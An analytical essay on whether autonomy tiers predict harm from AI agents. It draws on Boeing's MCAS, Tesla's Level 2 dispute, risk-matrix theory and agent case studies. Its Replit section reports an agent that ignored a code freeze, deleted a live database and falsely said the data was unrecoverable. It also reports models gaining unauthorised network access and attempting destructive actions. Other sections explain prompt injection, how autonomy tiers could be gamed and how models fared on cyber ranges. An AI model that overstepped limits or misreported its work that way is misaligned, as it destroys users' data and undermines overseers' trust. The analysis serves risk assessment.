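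The hazard rating looks most like motivated judgement. It followed official guidance, but Boeing had a contrary test result and strong commercial reasons not to pursue that result. The employees' written reasons show that the plan to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim was deliberate.

### The Level 2 label

Companies have argued openly about which side of a tier boundary their driving automation systems fall on. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and permit holders have to report collisions and how often a driver takes over. These rules don't cover systems that need a driver's constant supervision, which SAE International calls Level 2.

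In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that it didn't need one because an employee behind the wheel had to monitor the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles replied that the Volvos were autonomous test cars like those of other companies, which had obtained permits. The department revoked the registrations of 16 cars within days, and Uber got a permit the following year.

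Tesla took a similar position about a feature it sells to the public. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, it classed the city-driving part of its Full Self-Driving package as Level 2 because the driver has to supervise it at all times. The DMV initially accepted this, but in January 2022 it told Tesla it was reconsidering, partly because videos showed people using the system dangerously.

The DMV did penalise Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. In February 2026 it dropped a threatened suspension of Tesla's sales licence after the company changed its marketing. The feature remained at Level 2 after the dispute.

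Tesla's classification is defensible because SAE's levels depend on the driver's assigned role, not their behaviour. Gaming is therefore hard to prove and largely unnecessary, since a manufacturer can improve a system until it does almost all the driving and stay at Level 2 by still instructing drivers to supervise it. Drivers may well pay less attention as the system improves, so supervision can weaken without changing the system's level.

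Federal crash reporting avoids some of this problem. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. The requirements differ, but a company can't escape them altogether by labeling its system Level 2.

### The same moves with AI agents

Developers of AI agents could game autonomy tiers in similar ways. No public case appears to show a company doing this to get a lower tier, perhaps because few autonomy tiers impose binding duties yet. But the behaviour behind some of these methods is already known.

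| Move | Is the behaviour documented? | Is its use to lower a tier documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval steps that nobody reads | Feng and colleagues and IMDA warn of it | No, only predicted |
| One agent split into several low-tier ones | Partly: some agents consult a person while their sub-agents don't | No, only predicted |
| A declared level that users can change in settings | Yes | No, only predicted |
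| Access widened after classification | Documented for MCAS, predicted for agents | No, only predicted |

**Unread approvals** are the simplest way to game a tier boundary. A developer adds a prompt before each action, and the agent counts as closely supervised even if people approve everything without reading it. The prompt alone doesn't prove gaming, because the developer may have intended real supervision. An internal test like Boeing's, with its ten-second result, would be much stronger evidence if it showed that users missed most of the bad actions, especially if the developer kept claiming the lower tier.

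A company might **split** the office database agent into one agent that drafts changes but can't run them, another that marks drafts as ready, and a scheduled program that runs whatever is ready. The first agent only makes suggestions, the second only sorts files, and the program isn't an AI agent. Each part might therefore get a low tier, even though bad changes could now reach the live database without anyone seeing them. A company may also have good reasons to split an agent, such as giving each part fewer permissions. As with the safety systems, an assessor would have to follow the whole path from instruction to effect.

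**Changeable settings** let a developer declare that its agent asks before acting while giving users a switch that turns the questions off. Anthropic's usage data show that many Claude Code users have its actions approved automatically, which is an ordinary use of the product and not an attempt to evade a rule. But if the tier is based on the developer's declaration, the developer gets the lighter duties while its customers run a more autonomous agent.

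**Widening access** may not even count as gaming, because a tier based only on autonomy stays correct and nobody has to hide anything. Suppose a company classifies the reminder agent when it can only read the staff calendar and send emails, and later connects it to the payroll system so it can remind people about payday. The agent can now email everyone's salary to the whole office, but its autonomy hasn't changed. Similarly, MCAS activated without a pilot's command both before and after its redesign, but the redesign let it move the tail four times as far.

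### Countermeasures and their limits

Independent review is the obvious remedy for motivated judgement, since an outsider has no stake in avoiding a higher level, but it works only if the reviewer is independent in practice. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, whose employees did the work on the FAA's behalf. At least four of these employees prepared, approved or received the documents containing the ten-second result. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Inspector General later concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that such staff were independent enough.

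Reviewers also need enough information to disagree. After the first crash, the FAA judged that even an independent reviewer could not have assessed MCAS effectively from the safety document alone. King sees a milder version of this problem in LOPA meetings, where a team tends to accept entries that somebody filled in beforehand and look for fewer causes of its own. Someone reviewing an AI agent from only the developer's completed form would face much the same problem. Access to the agent, its logs and the developer's failed tests would help, but the review would take longer and cost more.

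Reassessment triggers cover products that change after classification. A rule could require a new assessment whenever an agent gets a new tool, credential or underlying model, or whenever a customer can turn off an approval step. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate with a trigger of this kind.

Someone still has to notice and report a change before it can trigger a review. King recalls a LOPA team whose drawing showed four tanks, although the site had removed two of them six months earlier, and the team couldn't agree on which two were left. An agent's tools and prompts can change far more often than a tank farm does. If every small edit triggers a full review, companies will treat the reviews as a formality or stop reporting edits. But a rule that covers only "significant" changes creates another boundary to argue about. A trigger tied to something measurable, such as permission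 to write to a new database, leaves less to argue about than one that depends on the developer's judgment.

Assessors can sometimes test behaviour instead of relying on declarations. An assessor who doubts that an approval step works can slip harmful proposals in among the ordinary ones and count how many the approver catches. Bridges and colleagues want similar evidence for operators who respond to alarms, and say that most companies have no programme for testing them.

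Such tests need a fair number of trials. Suppose a company says that its engineer misses no more than one bad database change in twenty. Even if the engineer catches every planted change, it takes 59 of them to support that claim with 95% confidence, because someone who missed one in twenty would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05 .$$

At four real bad changes a year, the company would wait almost 15 years to learn as much from experience.

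The conditions of a test matter as much as the number of trials. Boeing tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests left out the other alarms that a sensor failure triggering MCAS would also set off. An engineer who knows that a test is under way may also read more carefully than usual.

Companies can interfere with behavioural tests too. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before letting the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator sessions, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee. An assessor of AI agents would therefore need to choose the test cases and the participants, and keep both secret from the developer until the test is over.

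## How much can a single autonomy scale tell us about harm, even in principle?

Even if assessors always agreed on how autonomous an agent was and no company gamed its rating, an autonomy tier would record only one of the factors that determine how much harm an agent does. A simple model helps to show how much we can learn about harm from autonomy alone.

### A model of yearly harm

The expected yearly harm defined earlier is roughly the product of four factors:

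$$H = N \times p \times u \times L .$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an action contains a harmful error, $u$ is the share of those errors that no human catches in time, and $L$ is the average loss from an uncaught error. Autonomy mainly affects $u$, which rises to 1 when nobody checks the agent's actions.

The following table applies the model to the two office agents, with a new set of invented figures:

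| | Supervised database agent | Unattended reminder agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a harmful error | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of errors no human catches | 20% | 100% |
| Loss per uncaught error | $200,000 | $5 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$200,000** | **$5,000** |

The database agent makes five harmful errors a year, and the engineer catches four of them. The reminder agent makes 1,000 a year and nobody catches any, but those errors cost only $5,000 in total. The reminder agent ranks higher on an autonomy scale, although its expected harm is one-fortieth of the database agent's.

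If the company removed the engineer's approval, all five database errors would get through and cost $1 million, so autonomy still makes a fivefold difference to the harm that agent causes.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses almost the same model. It multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. In the paper's invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. If 85% of failures get through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000.

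Autonomy can also affect the other factors. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation, but acknowledge that companies might test highly automated systems more thoroughly, or that these systems might encounter more unusual cases because they handle more decisions. The loss per error can also grow if an error keeps doing damage until somebody notices. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a software update reactivated old code, which placed orders without human approval. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

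The model covers expected harm but not the worst plausible harm. An engineer who catches four in five errors makes a disastrous database change one-fifth as likely, but doesn't reduce the damage if one gets through. The model also counts all the harm an agent does, including harm that would have happened without it. For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies similar factors and then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The same correction would make sense for the reminder agent if it had replaced a receptionist who also sent people to the wrong room.

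### Autonomy's effect and its predictive value

People often confuse the claim that giving an agent more autonomy makes it more harmful with the claim that the most autonomous agents are the most harmful. Mitchell and colleagues make the first claim, about autonomy's effect, when they argue that risks grow as a user cedes more control. A regulator who uses autonomy tiers to decide which agents need the strictest duties is relying on the second, which is about autonomy's predictive value.

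An invented population of 200 agents shows how autonomy can fail to track harm. Half the agents do high-stakes work and half do low-stakes work, and in both groups an agent is five times as harmful at high autonomy as at low autonomy. Companies keep 90% of the high-stakes agents at low autonomy and give 90% of the low-stakes agents high autonomy.

| | Harm of each agent at low autonomy | Harm of each agent at high autonomy | Agents at low autonomy | Agents at high autonomy |
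|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes work | 100 | 500 | 90 | 10 |
| Low-stakes work | 1 | 5 | 10 | 90 |

The average harm in each tier is then

$$\text{low tier: } \frac{90 \times 100 + 10 \times 1}{100} = 90.1, \qquad \text{high tier: } \frac{10 \times 500 + 90 \times 5}{100} = 54.5 .$$

More autonomy makes each of these agents more harmful, yet the high-autonomy tier is less harmful on average. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The tiers also fail the ordering test. If a regulator draws one agent at random from each tier, the one from the high tier is more dangerous only 19% of the time.

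The result depends entirely on how companies match autonomy to stakes, which is the only thing that varies in the next table. In each row, the number of high-stakes agents at high autonomy equals the number of low-stakes agents at low autonomy, so each tier has 100 agents.

| High-stakes agents at high autonomy | Average harm, low tier | Average harm, high tier | Chance that a random high-tier agent is more dangerous than a random low-tier one |
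|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 90.1 | 54.5 | 19% |
| 50 of 100 | 50.5 | 252.5 | 75% |
| 90 of 100 | 10.9 | 450.5 | 99% |

In every row, high autonomy increases each agent's potential harm fivefold, but autonomy's value as a predictor of harm ranges from worse than a coin toss to nearly perfect. The high-autonomy tier has the higher average harm once more than about 16 of the high-stakes agents run at high autonomy. Only from about 30 is an agent drawn at random from that tier likely to be more harmful than one drawn from the low-autonomy tier.

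Confusing the two claims can lead to bad decisions in either direction. In the original population, the low tier accounts for 62% of the harm, so a regulator who inspected only the high tier would miss most of it. But a regulator who concluded from the averages that human approval was unnecessary would do far more damage, because removing it from the 90 supervised high-stakes agents would raise their combined harm from 9,000 to 45,000.

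Even a rule that adds supervision reduces harm mainly where the stakes are high. If a regulator required human approval for all 100 agents in the high tier, their total harm would fall from 5,450 to 1,090. Ten high-stakes agents would account for 92% of that reduction, and the companies running the other 90 would pay for reviewers who prevented very little harm.

### Why stakes and autonomy might move in opposite directions

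There is a simple economic reason to expect companies to supervise dangerous agents more closely. Suppose a human review costs $20. Reviewing a database change prevents, on average,

$$0.5\% \times 80\% \times \$200{,}000 = \$800$$

of damage. Reviewing a reminder prevents at most five cents of damage. A company that wanted to minimise its total costs would keep the engineer and leave the reminders alone, which is the arrangement that makes autonomy a misleading guide.

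*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a general rule for when to check a machine's reading of a document. If the machine is right with probability $q$, a review costs $c$, an error costs $L$, and a reviewed item is still wrong with probability $r$, then review pays only if

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L} .$$

For the reminder agent, $c/L$ is 20/5, or 4, so the right-hand side is negative and review is never worthwhile, however unreliable the agent is. For the database agent, the right-hand side is 0.9989, or 99.89%. The agent is right only 99.5% of the time, so review is worthwhile.

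Companies can also review some actions and not others. In a conceptual model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), unreviewed errors spread into later actions, so each additional unreviewed action is more costly than the last. If $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, and $\beta$ measures how fast errors spread, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

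$$a^* = \frac{c - h}{2 \beta h},$$

as long as this falls between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1.5$, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm is 30% of the cost of a review, but only 8% when it is 80%. Once the harm exceeds the cost of a review, the company should review everything. Srivastava and Sah reach the same conclusion from their own model, in which the cheapest level of automation falls as severity rises.

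All of this assumes that the company pays for the harm. Suppose customers bear 99% of the loss from a bad database change and the company bears only $2,000. A review then saves the company an average of $8, which is less than the $20 it costs, so the company has a financial reason to remove the engineer. Where liability is weak, dangerous agents could be given a lot of autonomy, which would make the tiers look much more accurate. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether more automated systems tend to do higher-stakes work, and only data from deployed agents can settle it.

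### How much variation can a tier explain?

The spread test asks whether most of the variation in harm lies between tiers. The harm model makes this easier to analyse because taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition:

$$\log H = \log N + \log p + \log u + \log L .$$

If the four factors vary independently, their variances add up too. Suppose the tier reveals only whether a person checks the agent's work. The share of the variation it can explain is then

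$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\log u)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log N) + \operatorname{Var}(\log p) + \operatorname{Var}(\log u) + \operatorname{Var}(\log L)} .$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of all agents have a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and the other half have none. Suppose also that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 30 in the loss per error, 10 in the number of actions and 3 in the error rate. Knowing whether an agent had a reviewer would then explain about 3% of the variation in harm. If reviewers caught 99% of errors, it would explain about 22%. With the 80% reviewer, it would explain more than half only if one standard deviation in everything else combined were less than a factor of about 2.2.

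The loss per error can vary enormously. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks the scale of its figures for insuring AI agents against large losses from real events, none of which were insurance claims for AI agents. These include $300 million from the disruption NotPetya malware caused at a FedEx subsidiary in 2017, and $2.3 billion that the company projected for the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. The larger figure is 460 million times the cost of a bad reminder, whereas a reviewer who catches 99% of errors reduces an agent's expected harm by only a factor of 100.

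A tier can explain more than this if autonomy is correlated with the other factors, because the tier then also reflects those factors. In the 200-agent example, the tier explains 11% of the variation in log harm when half the high-stakes agents run at high autonomy and 79% when 90 of them do. But it also explains 36% when only 10 of them do, even though the tiers are then in the wrong order. The share of variance measures how far apart the tiers are, not which one is higher, so tiers also need to pass the ordering test.

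Dividing a continuous scale into tiers also loses information. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the loss for two variables that follow a bell curve. When one is split at its average, it explains only about 64% as much of the variance in the other as it did before. Splitting it one standard deviation above the average, which would put about 16% of agents in the top tier, reduces that to about 44%.

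Under the same assumptions, two equal tiers could explain more than half the variation in log harm only if the underlying autonomy score had a correlation of at least 0.89 with it. More tiers help. Five well-placed ones would keep about 92% of the explained variance, and a correlation of 0.74 would be enough. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from relying on autonomy alone rather than from having few tiers. (Real agents may not follow a bell curve. The 79% above exceeds Cohen's 64% because those 200 agents form two separate clusters.)

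### Adding scores when harms multiply

Adding up scores for several factors is misleading when the factors multiply, because a very low value of one should then cancel out high values of the others. The unattended agent that can only call a calculator might score 5 out of 5 for autonomy and 0 out of 5 for access. Adding these scores gives 5 out of 10, the same as for a moderately autonomous agent with moderate access to a payroll system, while multiplying them gives zero.

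Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army example of a **risk matrix**, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and severity. The printed scores are weighted sums, with 0.4 on likelihood and 0.6 on severity, although Wall describes them as weighted products. An "almost certain" but negligible event scores 2.6, the same as an unlikely but serious one.

Adding scores can work if each point represents a fixed ratio, such as a tenfold increase, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The Army's weights would make sense if one step up in severity multiplied the harm by as much as one and a half steps up in likelihood. But the steps on an ordinary autonomy scale need not represent a fixed ratio. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 might barely change how many errors get through, while moving from Level 4 to Level 5 might multiply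 them by ten.

Multiplying autonomy and severity levels doesn't solve this either. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists arithmetic on such rankings among 24 problems with risk matrices. If the reminder agent has autonomy 5 and severity 1, and the database agent has autonomy 1 and severity 5, both score 5, even though their expected harms in the worked example differ by a factor of 40.

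### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The best-known critique of coarse risk categories, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is **range compression**, in which very different risks get the same rating. The high-autonomy tier in the 200-agent example has this problem because it contains agents with harms of 5 and 500.

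Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a simple matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.9 and a severity of 0.05 has one high rating, so it counts as a medium risk. A hazard with 0.45 on both scales has two low ratings, so it counts as a low risk. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.045 for the first hazard and about 0.2 for the second, so the "low" risk is more than four times as large.

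Redrawing the lines can't fully remove these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that hazards with equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve, because a more frequent hazard must be less severe to carry the same risk. The boundaries of a matrix are horizontal and vertical, so they always cut across such curves.

Cox therefore set a minimal standard called weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. In a matrix that meets this standard, no cell in the lowest severity column can have the top rating, because a small enough severity makes the product of severity and frequency small at any frequency.

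An autonomy-only scheme breaks this rule when stakes really differ. On a grid with autonomy up the side and severity along the bottom, it gives the whole top row the highest rating, including the cell for trivial harms. However, Cox's result that a consistent matrix gives its lowest rating to the entire bottom row doesn't carry over to agents. That result holds because frequency in the bottom row can fall to zero, but the share of errors that a human approver misses may never get close to zero. A supervised agent that could do great damage may therefore still deserve a high rating.

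The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. In Cox's example, they always add up to the same number. If that number is 0.75, frequency times severity is below 0.125 for every hazard rated medium by the simple matrix and at least 0.125 for every hazard rated low, so every comparison between the two categories is wrong. Cox calls matrices in such cases "worse than useless". Careful companies could create the same problem for autonomy tiers by keeping their most dangerous agents under the closest supervision.

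### The defence of coarse categories

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections transmissible by blood transfusion. Frequency and severity were correlated at −0.81, which should have made this a hard case for a matrix. The low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection in the medium category had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the low one.

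Vatanpour and colleagues had to invent additional hazards, based on a curve fitted to the data, to produce a reversal. Two of these landed in the medium category with risk scores of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated score of 10 was in the low category. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not rely on them alone. Their evidence is reassuring but thin, since it comes from 12 infections and they chose the severity scores themselves.

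Better scales can fix some of the problems. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, which separate risks better when they vary widely. If each category covers a tenfold range on both axes, two hazards in the same cell can differ by at most a factor of 100. On an ordinary scale that starts at zero, they can differ by any factor. The blood-infection matrix used logarithmic categories, which may partly explain why it did so well.

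Coarse categories may also be enough for initial screening. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a matrix as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first and which need no further attention for now. But even screening requires the top tier to contain more than its share of dangerous agents, and the high-autonomy tier in the original 200-agent example doesn't meet that requirement.

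Another defence is that precise numbers would mislead when there is little data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a proposal to rate AI risks in broad bands of likelihood and severity for this reason. Wall counters that experts' guesses don't become more reliable when they choose a category instead of a number, and that experts would be more useful helping to build a quantitative model. Both sides have a point, because a model built from guesses can look more precise than it is, and a category can hide that it rests on a guess.

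These replies justify measuring likelihood and severity roughly, but not leaving severity out. Sorting the original 200 agents into two tiers by stakes would explain 92% of the variation in log harm, while autonomy explains 36%, and in the wrong direction. That gap follows from the invented figures, in which stakes change harm a hundredfold and autonomy changes it only fivefold. With real agents, an assessor would also sometimes misjudge the stakes. But an assessor who can't say whether a bad database change would cost $50,000 or $500,000 can still tell that it would cost far more than a bad reminder.

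## With autonomy fixed, what do capability, access and environment change?

The invented office agents differed in their stakes by design. Comparisons between real agents can show how much capability, access and environment matter, as long as the human's role stays the same. If two agents both act without human approval and one does far more damage, autonomy can't explain the difference.

### Capability

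The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds **cyber ranges**, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, and AISI then built harder ranges.

The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed its design.

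AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all of which worked without human help:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A tier based on the human's role would be the same for all three models, although one never got in and the other two always did.

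The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore describe what the models can do, and a member of the public would achieve less with the released versions. There were also only twelve runs. All twelve succeeded, which shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate under these conditions is above about 78%.

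The models were much closer on short tasks. The security company Irregular tested two of them separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, gives average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% in evading detection.

Long tasks can magnify small differences like these. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at 94% of steps would complete it about 16% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99.9% would complete it 97% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so per-step success predicts completion less closely than this, but a test of short tasks could easily miss a large difference in what two agents can achieve.

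Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so its limits depend on how well the target is defended.

#### Why capability cuts both ways

A more capable model also makes fewer mistakes. If a new model makes a fifth as many bad database changes as the old one, the expected harm falls to a fifth as long as the agent's work stays the same. The expected harm rises if the company responds by giving the agent work in which each mistake does more than five times as much harm.

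Newer models can also be harder to misuse. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get around their cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

But anyone who does get through now has a far more powerful tool. On Zero Energy, the older model would have been no use to them at all. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would get through 59% of the time. (That leaves out OpenAI's monitoring of accounts, which might stop the attacker before the tenth attempt.)

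OpenAI's own risk ratings reflect this change. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one step below "Critical". OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its Zero Energy results support a Critical rating for both Astra models.

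Accidents can follow the same pattern as misuse. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of Mythos attempted destructive actions in only 0.3% of cases in one set of Anthropic's tests. It argues that as a model becomes more capable and people rely on it more, its remaining failures can become more severe even while its average behaviour improves. A regulator who looked only at the failure rate would therefore see an improvement even if the worst plausible harm had grown.

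### Access

An agent's access depends partly on its permissions, which determine what it may do with each tool. If the office database agent is allowed to add and correct orders but not delete tables, it can still get an order wrong, but it can't erase them all.

An agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that other systems check before they let it act, often allow more than its job requires. If a company lends the database agent an engineer's password, the agent can reach everything that engineer can, and it may find more passwords in the files it reads. A list of its official tools can therefore understate its access.

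Potential harm also depends on how sensitive the data is. Permission to read a file looks the same in the settings whether the file contains the canteen menu or every employee's salary.

Reversibility can change the loss from an error without changing anything the agent does. Suppose the database agent wipes the order records at a random moment and the company restores them from its latest backup. On average, the company loses the orders from half the time between backups, which is 12 hours if it backs up daily and 30 minutes if it backs up hourly. If the loss is proportional to the missing hours, hourly backups make it 24 times smaller than daily ones. They don't help if the agent can also delete the backups or has emailed the records to a stranger.

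Documents can also be wrong about an agent's access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An assessor who relied on the written description would have recorded no internet access. Such accidents seem to be rare, since Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

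### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

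When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted that it had ignored the freeze. It also said that the data could not be restored, which was wrong, because Replit's rollback feature recovered it. The agent's claim that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action.

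Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating each application's development database from its live one. It also started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The agent's autonomy tier depends on what the assessor looks at. On Reavis's scale, Lemkin's instruction during the freeze would put the agent at Level 1, where a person authorises each action. But the software didn't enforce the instruction, so in practice the agent was nearer Level 4, where people watch and step in when something looks wrong. It would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale throughout, because it wrote and ran its own code.

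Replit's two remedies show that the accident had more than one cause. An enforced approval step would have reduced the agent's autonomy and given Lemkin a chance to refuse. That might not have helped much, because Replit is popular with people who don't write code, and they may not recognise a destructive command. Separating the databases would have left the agent just as free to act, but the same command would have destroyed only a test copy. The backup, which also has nothing to do with autonomy, let Lemkin recover the data, so he lost only some time.

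### Untrusted content

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts come from its owner. In **prompt injection**, somebody exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a file. An agent that reads the text may follow them.

This makes the office reminder agent riskier than it looked. If only employees can add meetings to the staff calendar, the worst likely outcome is a wrong room number. But many calendars also accept invitations from outsiders. An outsider could write an invitation that instructs the agent to email the month's confidential meetings to a competitor, even if the agent's autonomy, model and permissions are unchanged.

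Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described the most dangerous combination in a June 2025 essay, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

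The outward channel is easy to overlook because it does not have to be email. An agent can leak data just by opening a web page, as in Heaton's example of the read-only agent.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025, in *Agents Rule of Two*. Under the rule, an agent should do no more than two of three things in a single session: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and be able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

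Here is how the rule would apply to four versions of the reminder agent:

| Version | Untrusted input | Private data | Can change or send things | Supervision needed under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff can add meetings | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can add meetings, but the agent sees only a public events calendar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can add meetings, but the agent only displays reminders to the meeting's host | Yes | Yes | No | No |
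| Outsiders can add meetings, and the agent emails anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four versions would fall in the same autonomy tier, because nobody checks the reminders in any of them. Meta's rule requires human approval only for the last version, in which an attacker could use the invitation to steal the data.

The rule does not cover some dangers. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do damage without access to private data, since an attacker might have it delete something. The Replit accident involved no attacker. The agent had sensitive access and could make changes, but untrusted input played no known part, so the rule would have allowed it to run unsupervised. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions such as giving an agent the fewest permissions it needs.

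### Other agents

An agent's environment may also include other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. No human supervised either arrangement.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the instructions stated that a missed case would be fatal. The agents had two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even a perfect program would then have cost

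$$\frac{27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, they chose between recommending popular news articles and avoiding misinformation.

Teams did worse than single agents on the safety goal in both tasks, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Drop in sepsis cases caught | Drop in the news safety score |
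|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, dropped 59 points, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis, but it had the smallest drop on the news task. Testing a single agent therefore gives little idea of how a team will behave, and a team that does well on one task may not do well on another.

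Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own parts of the program. They ran the whole program on real data less often than single agents, found fewer of the missed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average across all five models, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

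Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This made the teams safer without adding human supervision, since all the agents were still AI systems.

The study used only Claude models. Because safety and cost conflicted in its task, a team's lower safety score partly reflected a choice to save money. The gap might be smaller in a task without that conflict.

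Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people. In 77 scenarios, several users wanted more of a shared resource than was available. Either one agent acted for everyone or each user had a separate agent, and the separate agents could send each other messages. Here are some results for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
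|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running AI jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
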